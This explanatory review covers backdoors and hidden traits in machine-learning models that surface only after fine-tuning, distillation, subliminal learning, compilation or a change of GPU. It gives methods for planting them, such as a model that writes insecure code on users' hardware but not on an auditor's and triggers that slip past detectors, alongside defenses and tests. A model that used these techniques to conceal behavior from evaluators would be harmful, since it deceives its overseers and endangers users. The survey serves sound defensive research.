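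The attacker simulates short training runs on general data, without seeing the user's data, and searches for starting weights from which such runs produce the planted behavior. The table shows the percentage of responses with that behavior before and after users train the model on four ordinary datasets.

| Training data | Harmful answers, tampered Llama 3.2 3B | Harmful answers, untampered Llama 3.2 3B | McDonald's, tampered Phi-2 |
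|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| General instructions | 55.5 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| Programming | 89.9 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 94.7 | 24.2 | 65.3 |
| Medical questions | 92.1 | 22.5 | 43.8 |

The untampered Phi-2 never mentioned McDonald's. In the tampered model, training on general instructions failed to trigger the advertising, probably because they contain many normal answers to everyday questions and so teach the model the opposite of the planted behavior. Training on mathematics leaves such answers mostly unchanged. A third behavior, refusing harmless requests, was harder to trigger for the same reason and reached at most 25.2%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that attacks succeed much less often when the user's task conflicts with the planted behavior.

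Gloaguen and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to most training choices. A tampered Llama 3.2 1B mentioned McDonald's in 43.6% of answers after the default training on medical questions, and in 31.1% after five times as many steps. With LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, the rate was 8.8%. The rate was below 5% at all three other learning rates they tried, and 0.4% with a simpler training algorithm. These lower rates matter less to an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of people to fine-tune, since some of them will use the settings that work. The experiments stopped at 3 billion weights, so the attack's effect on large models is unknown.

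Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, studied image encoders, networks that turn pictures into features for other tasks. Their backdoor works only after fine-tuning and only on images with a faint pattern added. In one test, a user fine-tuned a tampered encoder to classify satellite images. It then labeled 87% of images with the pattern as parking lots, compared with about 0% before fine-tuning. The low rate before fine-tuning is weaker evidence of concealment than the low rates in language models, because the encoder could not yet do the task. It classified only 2% of the satellite images correctly, about as well as guessing among 45 classes.

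The remedy from 2018 did not work well here because its second step, fine-tuning, activates the backdoor. When Jin and colleagues pruned inactive neurons before fine-tuning, the backdoor still succeeded 60% of the time. Pruning after fine-tuning reduced this to 20% but also lowered normal accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the accuracy but raised the backdoor's success rate to 48%.

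However, the attacker must anticipate the user's task fairly closely. A backdoor prepared with photographs of house numbers almost never worked after a user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits. CLIP-Inspector, a detector built for one family of encoders, flagged all five tampered models of that family and cut the backdoor's success to about 2%.

Fine-tuning can also trigger an attack that was not designed to be triggered this way. Zhan and colleagues trained their tampered Llama on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and within 100 steps it mentioned McDonald's in 71% of its answers. After 1,500 steps it still did so in 46%. Training on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming questions with answers, never triggered the behavior. For the version that replies in Chinese to a secret phrase, WikiText raised the attack's success rate to 93% within 100 steps, while CodeAlpaca raised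 it only briefly, to 14%, before it fell back to zero.

One possible reason is that CodeAlpaca shows the model how to answer questions normally, while encyclopedia text changes the weights without correcting the model's answers. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause to future work. CodeAlpaca is not generally safe, because the same programming data triggered the attacks by Gloaguen and colleagues.

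Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor that is already active. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when users fine-tune backdoored agents, outcomes range from complete erasure of the backdoor to full persistence.

### Looking for the behavior before release

As with quantization, the most direct protection is to test the changed model. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the planted behavior emerged after a few hundred training steps, so a user could look for it early in a long run. The test has to cover more than the user's task, because a model trained on mathematics can score well on mathematics while its other answers contain advertising.

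An evaluator who receives only the released checkpoint cannot test every model that others will make from it. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest quantizing the checkpoint or adding random noise to its weights, then checking whether its behavior changes. This should work well against a tampered model that misbehaves after almost any change to its weights, and it takes far less computation than fine-tuning.

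Testing a model by rounding its weights would miss an attack that targets only pruning. Zhan and colleagues prepared one model only for the removal of small weights. It mentioned McDonald's in half of its answers after Wanda pruning, but in none after 4-bit rounding.

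## Traits and backdoors that surface in a distilled student

Quantization, pruning, merging and fine-tuning all start from the released weights, where an attacker can store a dormant behavior. A distilled student has its own weights, so any trait or backdoor it acquires must come through the training examples and the teacher's outputs on them.

Those outputs can carry more than the text of an answer. In the simplest form of distillation, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote. In another common form, it also learns from the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, or to every class if the models are image classifiers. Training then reduces a mixture of two errors:

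(1 − *λ*) × error on the given answers + *λ* × distance from the teacher's probabilities,

where *λ* sets the balance. A teacher can give the right answer and still assign slightly too much probability to a wrong one, and the student learns that as well.

Unexpected behavior in a student can arise in four ways. The student may inherit a backdoor from its teacher. It may misbehave even though its teacher passes every test. The training examples may be poisoned even though the teacher is sound. Or the student may acquire one of its teacher's traits from examples unrelated to that trait.

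### Backdoors inherited from the teacher

Most backdoors do not survive distillation. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues distilled six Llama 2 models that answered harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Each was distilled into a clean Llama 2 chat model with Alpaca, a public set of instructions. With the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers 10 to 93% of the time, and the students at most 5.7%. *INK* (2023) found much the same for four standard backdoors in image classifiers. The language model triggers were mostly odd strings such as "SUDO" that rarely occur in Alpaca, so the students had almost no chance to learn how their teachers responded to them.

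De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from three words that are each common in the training data but rarely occur together. One word alone seldom triggers the planted behavior in the teacher, but it makes that behavior slightly more probable, and the student is trained on many examples with this small bias. When they removed the examples containing any of the three words, the student's backdoor became much weaker.

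The table shows how often students gave harmful answers or replied in French, in percent, after distillation on Alpaca.

| Teacher and student | Harmful, with trigger | Harmful, without | French, with trigger | French, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.3 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3 | 5.1 | 62.8 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7 | 21.1 | 68.6 | 3.3 |

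The French replies are clear evidence that a student can inherit a backdoor, even when it and its teacher come from different developers. The harmful answers are weaker evidence, because the Mistral student gave them equally often with and without the trigger and so had not inherited a backdoor for them.

The attacker also has to guess which data the user will use for distillation. In one test with Llama 3 models, a trigger built for Alpaca produced harmful answers 23.9% of the time after distillation on Alpaca, but only 7.8% and 8.9% after distillation on two other datasets. Students of an untampered teacher gave harmful answers about 10% of the time. When the attacker prepared triggers for all three datasets, the rates were 16.9%, 59.9% and 36.9%.

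A newer method, on-policy distillation, passes backdoors on more efficiently if some training prompts contain the trigger. The student writes its own answer, the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, trained teachers to answer harmful requests that contained a fairly uncommon word, such as "procure" instead of "order". They put the trigger into 0.5% of the distillation prompts and supplied no harmful answers. Across four pairs of models, the students answered 31.7 to 71.7% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With the trigger in 2% of prompts, a Llama 3.2 3B student reached 89.2%, compared with 53 to 62% for three older kinds of distillation.

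Discarding every harmful answer that the student wrote during training did not prevent it from acquiring the backdoor. Averaging the teacher's log probabilities for each prompt with and without the trigger helped much more, because it removes the difference between the two. The student then behaved almost the same with and without the trigger. The backdoor therefore seems to pass to the student through the teacher's probabilities, where a text-only filter cannot detect it.

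A test of the teacher can reveal an inherited backdoor, but only if it includes the trigger. Fu and colleagues' teacher models misbehaved at least 85% of the time with the trigger and at most 10% without it. Reading the training data would probably not help, because it consists of ordinary requests, a few of which contain a slightly unusual word. A test of the student also needs the trigger, unless distillation has weakened the student's refusals in general. An ordinary safety test would have caught the Qwen student, which gave harmful answers 45% of the time.

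### A teacher that passes its tests

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Taught Well Learned Ill*, built image classifiers that ignore a trigger but produce students that respond to it. Their attack, SCAR, begins by choosing the trigger, a pattern of brightness changes across the whole image. They search for a pattern that makes both an ordinary teacher and its student give the label the attacker wants. They then train the real teacher in rounds. In each round, a stand-in student learns to imitate the current teacher, and the attacker adjusts the teacher to reduce

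*L*(*F*(*x*), *y*) + *αL*(*F*(*x* + *p*), *y*) + *βL*(*S*(*x*), *y*) + *γL*(*S*(*x* + *p*), *y*′).

Here *F* is the teacher, *S* the stand-in student, *x* an image, *p* the trigger, *y* the correct label and *y*′ the attacker's label. *L* measures the error, and *α*, *β* and *γ* weight the terms. The second term trains the teacher to correctly classify images that contain the trigger, while the last trains it so that its students misclassify them. The method is slow because the attacker must work out how changing the teacher would alter a student trained on it.

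On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger misled the teacher 1.5% of the time. It misled the students 77 to 99.9% of the time, across three student designs and three kinds of distillation. With larger photographs in 50 classes, it misled the teacher 2.1% of the time and the students 53 to 92% of the time. The users' distillation data contained no triggers or false labels.

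Chen and colleagues also ran the detector Neural Cleanse, which looks for a small change that would make a model assign any image to one class. It found nothing suspicious in two of three tampered teachers. In the third, it flagged two classes, but neither was the attacker's target. Chen and colleagues count this as a failed detection, but a cautious platform would still have rejected that model.

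Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, doubt that SCAR plants a backdoor at all. Its trigger may instead be a universal adversarial pattern, which misleads even untampered classifiers when added to almost any image. If so, students respond to the trigger because most classifiers would. In that case, the tampered teacher has only learned to resist it, and the student does not inherit this resistance.

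Wang and Zhao tested the idea with a simplified version of SCAR that had no stand-in student. They trained a teacher to resist the trigger, distilled students from it, and varied how much the trigger could change each pixel on a scale of 255. The second column shows how many percentage points the trigger added to an untampered teacher's probability of giving the attacker's label.

| Largest pixel change | Effect on untampered teacher | Tampered teacher misled | Students misled |
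|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5–4.9% |
| 16 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 29.9–34.0% |
| 24 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2–68.5% |
| 32 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 84.2–88.1% |

The attack misled students more than half the time only with triggers that already had a very strong effect on an untampered model. When Wang and Zhao used a weak trigger, which an untampered model nearly ignores, it misled students only about 2% of the time. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues replaced their own optimized pattern with a plain white square, the square misled students at most 2.1% of the time.

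The objection is convincing for the simplified attack and probably explains much of the original. It may not explain everything, because leaving out the stand-in student reduced the success rate from 86% to 31% in one of Chen and colleagues' tests. The missing control is to apply SCAR's trigger to students of an untampered teacher. Chen and colleagues list a 0% success rate for such students, but this is hard to reconcile with a trigger chosen to mislead exactly that kind of model, unless the test used a different trigger or none.

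Wang and Zhao's own attack works with a weak trigger, but the teacher also responds to it, so the students' backdoor is inherited. They fine-tune an ordinary classifier to respond to the trigger, using a hundredth of the normal learning rate. On CIFAR-10, the trigger misled the teacher 99.97% of the time and students 61 to 99.9% of the time. At the normal learning rate, the teacher learned the backdoor perfectly but students almost never inherited it. Wang and Zhao suggest that slow training mixes the backdoor into the teacher's outputs on normal images, so a student can learn it from clean data. Neither study demonstrates a clean teacher whose students respond to a weak trigger.

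Even if the objection is right, SCAR means that testing the teacher cannot show that the student is safe. An evaluator who tried the exact trigger on the teacher would find nothing, and neither would one who inspected the distillation data, which is clean. Testing the student with the trigger would reveal the problem. If the trigger is a universal adversarial pattern, a standard search for such patterns might also reveal it, without any knowledge of the attack. Chen and colleagues therefore advise developers to always test the student.

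### A sound teacher and poisoned examples

A teacher without a backdoor offers some protection against poisoned data. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of deer with a white square in the corner to a distillation dataset and labels them as frogs. Training on these labels leads the student to associate the square with frogs, but the student also learns from the teacher, which still classifies the pictures as deer.

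Ma and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, get around this protection by making the teacher's output match the false label. They start with a picture of a deer and alter its pixels slightly until the teacher classifies it as a frog. Then they add the white square, which covers about 1% of the picture, and check that the teacher still classifies it as a frog. If it does not, they alter the picture again. The false label and the teacher's probabilities then both train the student to make the same mistake. After distillation, the student tends to classify pictures with the square as frogs, while the square does not affect how the unmodified teacher classifies normal pictures.

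Ma and colleagues normally made poisoned images from all the training images of the chosen class, but they report that the attack still works with 10% of them. For CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, that would be 500 poisoned images, or about 1% of the training set. The attacker needs access to the teacher while preparing the images, which is easy if the teacher is public. The attacker must also get the images into data that the victim will use, which is plausible for datasets assembled from the web.

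The teacher has no backdoor, so testing it won't reveal the problem. Checking the data with the teacher also fails, because the attacker keeps only images to which the teacher assigns the false label. But a person looking at the images would see deer labeled as frogs, each with a white square in the same corner. The student scores well on normal images, so a test of the student would have to include images with the square to find the backdoor.

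### Traits from unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data with no visible connection to it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that most of the group first published in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In the best-known experiment, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano a standing instruction that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. They removed every reply that was not a correctly formatted list, which left no words, and kept 10,000 of the rest. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano, without the instruction, on these lists for ten epochs.

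When Cloud and colleagues asked the student to name its favorite animal, wording the question 50 ways, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such shift. Similar shifts occurred with other animals and with trees, and when the teacher wrote short programs instead of numbers.

More worrying traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They had it produce number lists and removed any that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave malicious answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, while students of well-behaved teachers did so less than 1% of the time. In another test, the same teacher solved school mathematics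 problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions that a judge model found harmless. A student trained on those solutions still gave malicious answers about 8% of the time, and some of them recommended murder.

#### The same starting point

Transfer was reliable only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect GPT-4.1. The only two different OpenAI models that influenced each other were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which an OpenAI developer has said share a starting point.

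Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this condition. In simplified form, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the student start from the weights that the teacher had before the change. On the training examples, the two models' outputs then differ by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each weight affects those outputs. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is proportional to

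*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, whatever the examples are about, unless the change had no effect on the outputs for those examples. If the student starts from different weights, the difference in outputs no longer depends only on *d*, and the argument fails.

The theorem gives only the direction of one small step, so it cannot predict that a preference for owls will rise to 60%. The condition may also have exceptions. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker transfer between different models but cites a study in which traits passed between model families through filtered records of agents' work. The condition is easy to meet in practice because companies often train new versions of a model on the outputs of earlier ones.

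#### Competing explanations

Liu and colleagues explain how many tiny signals could add up to a new trait. For each list of numbers, they calculate how much more probable it is under the owl instruction than under neutral ones:

*G* = log *P*(list | owl instruction) − average log *P*(list | neutral instruction).

Any single list may have a negative *G*, but the average over the teacher's own lists is positive whenever the instruction changes the lists at all. Training on them gradually pushes the student toward the state the instruction would have produced. For single training steps, *G* correlated only weakly with movement in that direction (0.05 to 0.27). Over 200 steps, the correlation was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging probably explains part of this increase, since the 200-step comparison used ten groups of examples rather than individual ones.

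An intervention by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence. They penalized the student whenever it moved too far in the direction of the trait, which reduced malicious answers from 29.6% to 6.5%. To use this defense, a developer has to know which trait to guard against.

Other researchers look for the signal in the teacher's accidental features. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect is stronger when noise is added to the teacher's weights, and that the data carry fine details of the teacher's internal activity as well as the general idea of the trait. Noise has no meaning of its own, so the noise result fits the finding that a model with different weights learns little from the same data.

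Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on LoRA. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it disappears when all the weights are trained or when the training text lacks the usual chat markers. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites Feng's finding that transfer occurs with every size of LoRA once the learning rate and amount of data suit that size. Feng's result weakens the claim that only certain LoRA settings work, but it does not settle whether the effect occurs when all the weights are trained.

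#### Attempts to reproduce it

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that Cloud and colleagues used for their main experiments, so outsiders trying to reproduce those experiments must use open-weight models. Cloud and colleagues had already found subliminal learning less consistent in Qwen and Gemma models. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) confirmed the effect in Qwen 2.5 7B, but found it weaker in Gemma 3 4B and saw almost no effect in Ministral 8B.

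The results also varied widely within Qwen. In one case, training on number lists raised the share of answers naming Donald Trump as the model's favorite politician from 0.06% to 78%. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. After training on these teachers' lists, only about half of the answers clearly chose one animal, compared with 99% before. Lists of chess moves had a weaker effect than lists of numbers, and single digits had a stronger effect than three-digit numbers. Subliminal learning therefore occurs outside OpenAI's models, but nobody can yet predict its strength from the model and the trait.

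#### Where a test would find the trait

A simple question about favorite animals would reveal the teacher's preference for owls, but the tester has to give the teacher the same instruction it had when it generated the data. Without that instruction, GPT-4.1 nano has the same weights but no special preference for owls.

Inspecting the data is much less promising. Cloud and colleagues read the most common outputs, asked a model to look for hints of the trait, and put the data into a model's prompt instead of training on it, but none of these methods reliably exposed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the lists of a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* suggests that inspecting the gradients, the weight changes that the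 data would cause in training, may work better.

Testing the student is the most direct check, and it requires no secret trigger because the trait appears in answers to ordinary questions. But the test has to cover subjects absent from the training data. A developer who trained a model on mathematics solutions and tested it only on mathematics would have missed the recommendations of murder.

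## Predictions that change with the compiler or the GPU

Quantized, pruned and distilled models have different weights from the model that an evaluator tested. A different compiler or GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models) changes only how a machine computes with the weights. The differences are usually tiny, and engineers generally consider them harmless, but since 2025 researchers have built models whose output depends on these differences.

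### Why GPUs disagree about a sum

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of two GPUs returning different results for the same calculation. If every number in a 100 by 100 grid is 0.01, the squares of those numbers add up to exactly 1. Using a matrix multiplication to compute the sum, Nvidia's A100 gives 0.99999994 and the newer H100 gives 0.99999905.

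Both GPUs round as they add, but they split the sum into different parts. Nvidia's software chooses the size and number of the parts to suit the chip and the shape of the matrices, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains. The circuits that multiply small matrices also keep more digits of intermediate results in some generations of chip than in others. Even a program set to use 32-bit arithmetic may run at lower precision, because these circuits often shorten the inputs, keeping 10 bits for the digits of each number instead of 23.

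Such differences rarely affect a classifier, which computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest. Let *g*₁ be the winning class's lead over the runner-up on one GPU, and *g*₂ the lead of that same class on another GPU. The runner-up wins on the second GPU if *g*₂ is negative, which is possible only when

*g*₁ < |*g*₁ − *g*₂|,

that is, when the lead is smaller than the discrepancy between the GPUs. Inputs with a lead of zero form the model's decision boundary, and only inputs very close to it are at risk. An attacker can create a disagreement by shrinking the lead, by changing the discrepancy, or both.

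### A backdoor for one GPU

Möller and colleagues imagined a company that inspects a model on a development GPU and serves it on a more powerful one. They picked an image and trained the classifier until its two highest scores for that image were almost equal, while keeping the weights close to the original. They then made many variants of the model that round differently. Some variants rearrange the weights in a way that would not change the output in exact arithmetic, and others flip five bits in the weights. They ran the variants on both GPUs until they found one that labeled the image differently on each. They had to search because rounding errors do not vary smoothly with the weights, so ordinary training cannot control them.

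The tests covered three image classifiers (ResNet-18, EfficientNetV2-S and a Vision Transformer), three number formats and five Nvidia setups: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000 and a virtual slice of an A100 (slicing lets several users share one chip). For each pair of setups, the group attacked 100 randomly chosen images, one at a time.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the attack's average success rate across each GPU's pairings was 94 to 100%, with one exception. In the two 16-bit formats, the attack almost never failed. The tampered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose them.

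The exception was ResNet-18 on the A100 and its virtual slice, which gave bit-identical results and so left the attacker no difference to exploit. On the other two classifiers, the same pair gave different results and the attack worked. The way users share a chip can therefore change a model's output.

The attack can also target a single GPU, so that the model misclassifies the image on that GPU and labels it correctly on all the others. In most cases, Möller and colleagues succeeded at least 90% of the time. For the Vision Transformer, the rate fell to between 64% and 69% on three of the GPUs.

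The attack's main weakness is that it works only on images the attacker chose in advance, each of which needs its own near-tie. The success rate stayed above 50% with up to four images in one model, but the attack became ineffective with more. The attacker must also get the chosen image to the victim's model.

Making one operation consistent across GPUs would probably not stop the attack. The Vision Transformer's first layer often caused most of that model's discrepancy, but the attack worked just as well on pairs of GPUs where this layer gave identical results. In the other two classifiers, small discrepancies accumulated over many layers.

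### What a compiler rewrites

A compiler can produce similar discrepancies on a single chip, because it merges and reorders a model's operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, illustrate the merging with a very small network:

before compilation: ((0.1 × *x* + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

after compilation: 0.1 × *x* + 0.2

The compiler has done part of the calculation in advance, which saves time whenever the model runs. The two lines are equal in exact arithmetic but not on a computer. With *x* = 1 and 64-bit numbers, the original gives 0.30000000000000004. The compiler calculates 0.3 − 0.1 as 0.19999999999999998 instead of 0.2, and the compiled version gives 0.3.

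Chen and colleagues compiled three ordinary image classifiers with three widely used, unmodified compilers (PyTorch's own, Apache TVM and ONNX Runtime) on both a CPU and a GPU. In every case the scores changed slightly, by about a millionth at most, but none of the labels changed on 100 test images. From this check, a developer could reasonably conclude that compilation is safe for typical images and weights that nobody has tampered with, but not for weights that an attacker has designed to exploit the compiler.

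### A backdoor that compilation switches on

Chen and colleagues designed such weights by placing the near-tie inside the network instead of at its output. Many networks contain units that output zero when their input is below a threshold and a positive number when it is above. Suppose that a small pattern in the corner of an image raises the input of one such unit to 0.7310584 in the original model and 0.7310586 in the compiled one. If the threshold is 0.7310585, the unit outputs zero in the original model and a positive number in the compiled one. The attacker trains the later layers to output a chosen label whenever this unit's output is positive. Normal images stay below the threshold in both versions because the attacker picked a pattern that produces unusually high values.

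The pattern works on almost any image, which makes this attack much broader than the one on GPUs. The group tested six classifiers with the three compilers on a CPU and a GPU, 36 combinations in all. The pattern produced the attacker's label about as often as chance before compilation and 96.6 to 100% of the time afterward. On images without the pattern, the compiled and original versions agreed more than 99.9% of the time. Tampering lowered accuracy by up to three percentage points, but a user would notice this only by comparing the model with an untampered one.

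Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to clean models' scores, although a conventional backdoor stood out clearly. This is unsurprising because the detectors look for signs of a working backdoor, which the uncompiled models don't have. The paper reports no scans of the compiled models, so the detectors might still be useful there.

An attacker who guesses the wrong compiler may fail. When Chen and colleagues prepared a model for one compiler and ran it with another, the attack's success rate varied widely, although for one model prepared for ONNX Runtime on a CPU, the attack succeeded 100% of the time in all six settings. They could also deliberately restrict the attack to one setting, so that one classifier gave the attacker's label 99.8% of the time with PyTorch's compiler on a GPU and no more often than chance in the other five settings.

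### Popular models that nobody had tampered with

Chen and colleagues also looked for compiler-induced changes in 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, including a Microsoft image classifier with almost 230 million downloads. They started with ordinary photographs and adjusted them until a model's two highest scores were nearly equal. If compilation then changed the label, they kept replacing the less important pixels with random values as long as compilation still changed the label at least 80% of the time. They call the remaining pixels a natural trigger and found such triggers for 31 of the 100 models.

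An unmodified compiler can therefore change the decisions of an untampered model, but "trigger" is a strong word for these patterns. They are large, and in one example the group could replace 25,373 pixels, about half of a standard 224 by 224 image. The label also changes only between two classes that the model already rated almost equally. Surprisingly, such a close tie persists after random changes to half the image, and the paper does not explain why. The finding is little evidence of how often compilation changes the label of an ordinary photograph, because the group had to search for images where it would.

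### From one label to a long answer

Accidental changes are more likely in a language model than in a classifier, because a language model makes a decision for every token it writes and a classifier makes only one per input. If a change of GPU altered one token in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one change with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Every token after the first change would then build on different text. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that its sample outputs may not match word for word on another GPU.

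Most of these changes replace one reasonable wording with another, but some affect the substance. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The scores for "yes" and "no" differed slightly between three combinations of software and hardware, and on one of them the answer flipped. If refusing and complying have nearly equal scores at the start of a response, a similar difference could decide whether the model refuses. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that the success rate of jailbreak prompts against one 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points when only the serving program changed. That is large enough to change how two models rank in a safety comparison, but the result comes from a single model and may not be typical.

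Deliberate attacks are harder to extend to long text. The GPU attack by Möller and colleagues could not give a language model a general behavior, such as writing insecure code, because it needs a separate near-tie for every prompt. The compiler attack by Chen and colleagues is more adaptable. It also worked on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, with a 99% success rate after compilation. But those models only labeled computer programs and Yelp reviews, so the result does not show that the attack can control a generated answer.

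### Later attacks on language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the model is run in a faster way. The researchers tested it on seven chat models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They found a layer where the faster execution shifts the model's internal values in a consistent direction, edited a small part of that layer to magnify the shift, and trained the later layers to respond to it.

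The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer to prompts containing the trigger word, averaged over all models and four tasks. CUDA Graphs is an Nvidia feature that records a sequence of operations and replays it with less delay. The 8-bit row is a useful comparison because quantization disturbs the calculation more.

| Faster execution | Attacker's answer, ordinary execution | Attacker's answer, faster execution |
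|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's compiler | 11% | 85% |
| CUDA Graphs | 41% | 60% |
| 8-bit quantization | 4% | 95% |

The compiler result is strong, but the CUDA Graphs result is not. Each task offered only two answers, so random guessing would give the attacker's answer half the time. The success rate fell from 85% to 55% when models prepared for PyTorch's compiler ran on vLLM instead.

Wang and colleagues compared the model's scores for two possible answers rather than generated text, so these experiments do not test long answers either. They do give one example of generated replies, to a request for help with hacking. The compiled model agrees to help, but the uncompiled one also begins to offer a strategy after apologizing, so the example is poor evidence that compilation can switch off a refusal.

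Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *FloatDoor*, provide the best test so far, because their models wrote whole pieces of code and needed no trigger in the prompt. They first ran Qwen3-4B on 23 platforms, including Nvidia GPUs, Google's AI chips and ordinary processors from several companies. The model's internal values differed measurably between all the platforms except two pairs of processors. All four of these processors lack native support for the model's 16-bit format and emulate it with 32-bit arithmetic.

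The attack first trains some middle layers to magnify the difference between platforms into a stable internal signal, then trains the later layers to behave differently depending on that signal. In a harmless demonstration, the model began each reply with an invisible character that identified its platform. The character was correct 92 to 99% of the time, and accuracy was lowest for two closely related GPUs, the H100 and H200.

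Loose and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to write insecure code when run on an A100, representing users' hardware, but not on an H200, representing an auditor's. On programming tasks that invite security mistakes, the model wrote vulnerable code 49.0% of the time on the A100 and 15.7% on the H200. Before the second stage of training, the rate was 11.8%. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by less than two points.

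This shows that a GPU-dependent backdoor can affect generated text on prompts the attacker has never seen. It is less clear whether the attack would work on a busy server, because the group processed one request at a time and batching changes the order of additions. The attacker needs access to the same type of platform as the victim, but not to the victim's own machine. By contrast, the attack in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) requires tampering with the chip itself.

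### Defenses

Further training on clean data was the most reliable remedy where researchers tried it. A single training step left at most 6% of Möller and colleagues' backdoors working. Wang and colleagues reduced their attack's success rate from 85% to 0.6% by retraining the later layers. Retraining was less effective against Chen and colleagues' attack, which still worked 24%, 18% and 5% of the time on three classifiers, where chance would give about 10%, 10% and 1%. Retraining also changes the model's weights, so the developer would have to repeat any safety tests.

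Changing the number format helps mainly when the attacker has not prepared for it. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic cut the success rate of Loose and colleagues' invisible marker from 100% to below 1%, but it makes the model slower. Möller and colleagues built backdoors directly in 32-bit arithmetic that worked well, and 10 to 25% of them survived when the same models ran partly in 16 bits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, higher precision made the backdoor easier to find but did not remove it. The models gave the attacker's answer to triggered prompts about 77% of the time whether compiled or not.

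Small disturbances also have unpredictable effects. Removing 10% of the weights disabled Loose and colleagues' marker with almost no loss in the model's ability, but they did not test an attacker who expects pruning. Adding noise to the weights gave erratic results, and moderate noise left the marker working 65% of the time. Random noise in the input reduced Wang and colleagues' success rate only to 47% on average. Changing the batch size eliminated some of Möller and colleagues' backdoors but left others almost fully effective.

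Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software, does not yet solve the problem for compilers. Chen and colleagues point out that existing methods look for logical errors, whereas these rounding differences arise in a compiler that is working as intended. *ProCerDCL* (2026) checks statistically whether the probability of a discrepancy stays within a chosen bound. This helps against accidental discrepancies but offers little protection against a backdoor whose trigger almost never occurs in the test inputs.

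Testing the model on the hardware and software that will serve it is the most direct defense, but how well it works depends on the attack. A standard security test on an A100 would have exposed Loose and colleagues' model, because the insecure code appeared without a trigger. The same test would probably miss Chen and colleagues' backdoor unless it included the right pattern, and Möller and colleagues' unless it included the chosen image.

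## Serving faults and the effect of batching

The compiler and GPU backdoors required an attacker to prepare the weights. Models that nobody has tampered with also behave differently after deployment, because companies keep altering the software that runs them and because the number of requests a chip processes together affects its arithmetic.

### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. In August and September 2025, three faults in this infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in unusual detail.

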